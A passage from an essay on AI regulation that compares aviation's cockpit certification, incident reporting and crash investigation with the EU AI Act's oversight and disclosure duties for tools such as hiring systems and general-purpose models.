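US rules adopted in 2013 require new airliner designs to have cockpit equipment that behaves predictably and unambiguously and that lets pilots intervene. Paragraph 1 of Article 14 has a similar aim. The main difference is that an aviation regulator examines the cockpit before the aircraft enters service, while the maker of a hiring tool will assess its own interface.

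### Can general-purpose software be regulated like an aircraft?

Developers can reasonably reply that general-purpose AI can't be regulated like aviation. An airliner does one job, and a regulator can spend years examining it. A general-purpose model might draft a birthday message and then summarise a patient's records, and its developer may replace it within months. No regulator could certify it for every use, and licensing more than a billion users would be absurd.

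This is a good argument against certifying such models as a whole, but a weaker one against regulating what people do with them. Aviation regulators set lighter rules for some aircraft than for airliners, and in the United States a person can fly a small single-seat ultralight without a licence. The AI Act also sets most of its duties by use. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a hiring tool takes on the provider's obligations. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, and a similar rule would have helped AECL's customers.

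The objection also applies more to some of aviation's institutions than to others. Training and checks for a specific system make sense for a radiologist who uses the same software every day, but not for an office worker who uses a chatbot for 20 different tasks. Confidential reporting doesn't require a system to have a single purpose. Anyone could report that an agent had deleted the wrong files, whatever they were using it for, and the main cost would be paying staff to read the reports and look for patterns.

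Investigation is harder to transfer from aviation, where crashes get noticed. If an AI system wrongly rejects someone for a job, that person will probably never learn of the mistake, even though Article 26 will require the employer to disclose that it used the system. Individual cases may not look like accidents, so an investigator who waits for reports would miss most of the harm. For such systems, regulators would learn more by submitting test applications with known answers and counting how many of the system's mistakes the human reviewers correct.
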